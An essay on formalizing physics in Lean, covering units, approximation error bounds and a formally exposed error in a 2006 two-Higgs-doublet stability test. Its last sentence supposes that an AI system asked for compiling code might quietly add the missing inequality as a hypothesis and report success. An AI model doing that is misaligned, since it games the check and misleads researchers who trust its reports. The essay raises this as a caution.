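In their October 2026 perspective article, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith write that a proof assistant checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and that the rest requires scientific judgment and, where relevant, measurements.

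The first four premises yield a prediction that can be tested with a stopwatch. Suppose a student releases the weight at 60° and measures 2.15 seconds instead of the predicted 2.01. An accepted proof of a faithful statement rules out a slip in the calculus, so she doesn't need to recheck the derivation. The discrepancy arises because the equation replaces sin θ with θ, which is accurate only for small angles. At 60° the true period is about 7% longer than the formula gives.

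### Objects, models and starting points

Yin and colleagues point out that physics texts use one name for an object and its mathematical model. The same object also often has several models. Krippendorf and colleagues give the example of electromagnetism, where fields can be smooth functions, distributions (a generalization of functions) or geometric objects. The choice of model determines what a theorem covers. The charge density of a point charge is a distribution, so a theorem about smooth charge densities doesn't apply to it, although a textbook may use the same symbol ρ for both.

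Physics papers also mix assumptions, calculations and interpretation, and somebody has to separate them before writing any code. The assumptions can enter Lean as hypotheses of a theorem or as added axioms. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against axioms, because incompatible ones can invalidate everything built on them. If one file has an axiom that the momentum of every particle is mv and another has an axiom that it is γmv, the two axioms contradict each other for any moving particle with mass, and Lean can prove any statement from them. The two formulas don't conflict if they are hypotheses of separate theorems.

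Physlib, formed when PhysLean merged with a quantum information library, lets each development begin where physicists would begin and connects it to deeper theory later if somebody proves the connection. *Autonomous formalisation of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics grounded in axiomatic foundations* (Koppens, 2026) describes a stricter design. An AI system built a library from a textbook, a mathematical foundation and the postulates of quantum mechanics, keeping the postulates in a separate, formally enforced layer. Without human intervention in the content of any item, it formalized 505 of the 509 items in its scope and corrected 24 errors in the textbook. It then used the library for three research papers and 28 landmark theorems.

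Putting the physical assumptions in a separate layer lets a reader see them all in one place. This is useful for quantum mechanics, whose postulates physicists agree on and have tested thoroughly, but many other fields have no such postulates. The layer also doesn't show whether a particular laboratory device behaves like the two-level system in a theorem.

### Approximations as error bounds

In a small Lean example, Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle by its mass, its velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. They give it the kinetic energy ½mv² and prove that this is never negative. A comment above the definition describes the particle as nonrelativistic, but Lean does not check comments. It would therefore accept the definition's use for an electron at 0.8c, where ½mv² is less than half of the true kinetic energy.

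They suggest putting such conditions into the hypotheses, together with a bound on the error. With the function `gamma` from the earlier example of a particle at the speed of light, a statement of this kind could read:

```lean
theorem kinetic_energy_approx (m c v : ℝ) (hm : 0 < m) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hv : |v| ≤ c / 10) :
    |(gamma c v - 1) * m * c ^ 2 - m * v ^ 2 / 2| ≤ (m * v ^ 2 / 2) / 100
```

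The first expression between the bars is the relativistic kinetic energy, which differs from ½mv² by less than 1% at speeds up to a tenth of the speed of light. The hypothesis `hv` restricts the theorem to these speeds and also keeps `gamma` away from its default values. Anyone who cites the theorem has to supply a proof of `hv`, which for a real electron rests on an assumption based on a measured speed.

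Physicists rarely write down such error bounds. Krippendorf and colleagues think formalization would force them to, but it does so only if they also state the exact theory. For example, a proof checker doesn't require an error bound to accept a theorem that starts from ½mv² and never mentions relativity.

It also matters which error the theorem bounds. Krippendorf and colleagues mention a method that certifies how closely a neural network's approximate solution satisfies a differential equation throughout a region. Bounding the approximate solution's distance from the true one requires further assumptions. For example, if an approximate solution to x″ = x has the correct initial values but its x″ and x differ by a constant 0.001, its error grows exponentially and reaches about 11 at t = 10.

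### Units

Many formalizations declare every physical quantity as a bare real number. Suppose an author wants the speed v at which a stone lands after falling from height h. The energy at the top is mgh, but the author leaves out g:

```lean
theorem landing_speed (m h v : ℝ) (hm : 0 < m)
    (energy : m * h = m * v ^ 2 / 2) :
    v ^ 2 = 2 * h :=
  mul_left_cancel₀ hm.ne' (by linarith)
```

The hypothesis equates a mass times a length with an energy, and the conclusion equates a squared speed with a length. Lean accepts both because all of these quantities are entered as real numbers. For a fall of 20 metres, the formula gives 6.3 metres per second, but the correct speed is 19.8. If the same height is entered as 65.6 feet, the formula gives 11.5 feet per second, which is only 3.5 metres per second, whereas a correct law of motion would give the same speed in either unit.

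The same theorem would be right in other units. With a time unit of about 0.32 seconds, g equals 1, and 6.3 metres per unit of time is 19.8 metres per second. Physicists often choose units that make constants such as c equal to 1, and then drop the constants. So the theorem may contain a mistake or follow this convention, and the code doesn't show which.

Lean can catch dimensional errors, such as equating a length with a time, if each dimension has its own type, as in the Lean4Physics benchmark. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025) defines dimensions and proves that they form an Abelian group under multiplication, so multiplying or dividing two dimensions always gives another, as when length divided by time gives speed. But quantities can be added or equated only if they have the same dimension.

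Terence Tao wrote a units library of this kind for fun, according to his July 2025 post in the Zulip Chat Archive. It has a separate type for each dimension, and quantities combine only in consistent ways. Separate types are awkward for `ring`, which works inside a single number system. Users convert their quantities into one large ring that contains every dimension and do the algebra there, according to the documentation, *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*. The library covers only scalars, not vectors.

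*lean-units*, a small library by Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, also checks dimensions when the code compiles and includes SI and imperial units. According to its page, formal proofs that rely on dimensional analysis still need more work. In PhysLean's *Units on Length*, a unit of length is equivalent to a positive real number. The library postulates the metre, defines the other units from it, and divides one unit by another to get a conversion factor.

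These tools are not yet routine. Krippendorf and colleagues list dimension checking among the tactics that could still become separate projects, and the Physlib code for the Higgs potential, discussed next, declares both squared masses and dimensionless couplings as real or complex numbers. Dimension checking also misses some errors. It would reject v² = 2h but accept v² = 3gh, which has the right dimensions but the wrong factor.

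### The two-Higgs-doublet potential

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of complex-valued fields. A popular extension adds a second doublet. The extended model's potential, V, assigns an energy to every combination of field values. V must have a lower limit, because otherwise the theory has no state of lowest energy. Physicists call a potential with a lower limit stable.

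In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, published a test for stability that became a standard reference. The potential has 14 real parameters, but they found a compact way to write it. They describe the fields by an overall size K₀, which is never negative, and a vector k of length at most 1, which captures how the two doublets compare. Then

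V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k),

where the functions J₂ and J₄ depend on the parameters.

For a fixed k, this is a quadratic in K₀. It is bounded below if J₄ is positive, or if J₄ is 0 and J₂ is not negative. The 2006 paper claimed that the whole potential is stable exactly when this condition holds for every k.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, showed that the claim is false. The condition is necessary, but it guarantees only a separate lower limit for each k, while stability requires a single limit for all k. The Trotter task contained the same quantifier error because it let K depend on the number of steps.

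His counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is 0 only if k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is also 0 and the potential passes the 2006 test. To see that it is unstable, take k = (cos s, −sin s, 0) for a small positive angle s. J₂ is then negative and J₄ positive, so the quadratic has its lowest value, −J₂²/(4J₄), at K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄). This value equals −¼ cot²(s/2), which decreases without bound as s approaches 0.

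| Angle s | Field size K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 10° | 376 | −32.7 |
| 1° | about 376,000 | about −3,280 |
| 0° | Any | 0 |

Each row has a lowest value, but these lowest values fall without limit as s approaches 0. At exactly 0° the potential is flat, so that direction looks safe. Tooby-Smith expects many readers to mistake this potential for a stable one.

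### How formalization exposed the error

Tooby-Smith was trying to add standard results to Physlib, not to find mistakes. He thought the job would be routine, and he picked the 2006 paper because its mathematical style made it easy to formalize and unlikely to be wrong.

In Lean he had to define stability explicitly, as the existence of a number c such that c ≤ V for all values of the fields. He then followed the paper's argument, replacing the fields first with K₀ and three other real numbers and later with K₀ and k. Each new version of the definition still began with "there is a number c". The paper's final condition has no c, so the remaining step had to show that c was unnecessary. That step has no valid proof.

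Failing to find a proof would not have shown that the claim was false. Tooby-Smith therefore proved the opposite in Lean. With J₂ and J₄ in place of the library's longer names, the theorem is:

```lean
∃ P, ¬ PotentialIsStable P ∧
  ∀ k, ‖k‖ ^ 2 ≤ 1 → 0 ≤ J₄ P k ∧ (J₄ P k = 0 → 0 ≤ J₂ P k)
```

In words, some choice of parameters P gives an unstable potential that meets the 2006 condition. He also proved a corrected test. The potential is stable if and only if there is a single constant c ≥ 0 such that, for every k, J₄ ≥ 0 and, if J₂ < 0, then J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄. The last inequality keeps the lowest value for each k at or above −c.

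People did nearly all of this work. Tooby-Smith reports no extensive use of AI and argues that readers can be more confident the code means what it should because humans wrote and checked it. So the case is good evidence for formalization, but not for AI-generated formalization.

Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected their paper. They added the missing inequality, thanked Tooby-Smith in a footnote, and noted that their main theorem alone doesn't decide the marginal case, in which J₄ and J₂ are both 0 for some k. The error affects only that case. If J₄ is positive for every k, it has a positive minimum, so V can't fall without limit.

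Some physicists avoid the marginal case altogether. In a June paper, *Assessing boundedness from below in the Z2 × Z2-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*, Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (2026) call it "tricky" and require the part of the potential that corresponds to J₄ to be strictly positive. This stricter rule is safe, but it rejects some stable potentials, such as the one with J₂ = 1 and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², which is never negative.

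The correction concerns the mathematics of the model, so the other premises are as open as before. The 2006 analysis is classical, and Maniatis and colleagues say a more detailed study should include quantum corrections. Experiments are needed to determine whether nature has a second Higgs doublet.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a research-level physics paper. Because it turned up in one of the first papers anyone tried to formalize, he worries that there are many more. One paper is too few to estimate how common such errors are, but the worry is reasonable, since Browning and colleagues found omissions, mostly trivial, in seven of 50 Annals papers. Tooby-Smith expects his correction to have little effect on later results.

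### Does formalization add much to physics?

A sceptic could argue from that last admission that physicists can often work well without a proof. The paper stood for twenty years, and the mistake apparently did little damage. A marginal potential requires J₄ to touch 0 exactly, so a random search of the parameters would practically never produce one. Such searches would therefore not have exposed the error, and the error would hardly have affected them. The sceptic could also point to Jurčiukonis and colleagues, who trained neural networks that recognize stable potentials in their three-doublet model with close to 99.9% accuracy.

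The broader doubt is that derivations aren't the hard part of physics. Writing about AI benchmarks rather than formalization, Sous (2026) argues in *Is Physics Dead?* that physicists mostly have to find the idealization that discards almost everything and keeps what matters. Robert Laughlin guessed a wavefunction that explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which many electrons interact strongly, and won a Nobel Prize for the explanation. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied phase transitions in three dimensions by solving the problem in 4 − ε dimensions as an expansion for small ε, then setting ε to 1. A proof assistant could have checked the algebra in either case, but not the valuable parts, which were the guess and the jump to ε = 1.

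Yin and colleagues accept the premise but draw the opposite conclusion. They say physics is full of assumptions and occasional hand-waving that still suffice to predict experiments, and therefore needs formalization more than mathematics does. They don't propose to formalize everything, and their quantum computing library leaves out the textbook's intuitive arguments and essay questions because these aren't mathematical statements.

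Krippendorf and colleagues expect the first benefits in fields with long or disputed derivations, such as quantum field theory, and consider fields that depend on fitted models less suitable. They concede that a formal theory may draw attention to loopholes and boundary cases while concealing the physical meaning. Their best argument concerns claims about every possible model of some kind, such as the claim that no theory with certain properties can explain dark matter. No number of successful examples can establish such a claim. The 2006 stability test was such a claim, about all potentials with two doublets, and it failed for potentials that examples would hardly ever have included.

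I find no real conflict between that argument and Sous's examples, since a guess has to come before anybody can prove its consequences.

 

The advocates differ more over who has to read the code. Koppens's system assigns review and repair to AI agents. Krippendorf and colleagues think an AI reviewer helps, but consider it debatable whether anyone can trust results whose definitions no human has checked. They want shared libraries in which people review each contribution. Physlib already keeps a separate area, PhyslibAlpha, for code that has had a lighter review. Both groups have a stake in the answer. Tooby-Smith started Physlib and helps maintain it, while Sarra and all four people behind AxQM have ties to Axiomatic AI, a company that builds formalization tools.

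AI has weakened the objection that formalization takes too long, since a line of physics that once took a day to formalize can now take minutes. But Krippendorf and colleagues warn that nobody feels much pressure to read a proof produced that quickly. Tooby-Smith found the Higgs error while working through the argument largely by hand. An AI system told to produce code that compiles might also have found the error, or it might have added the missing inequality as a hypothesis and reported success.
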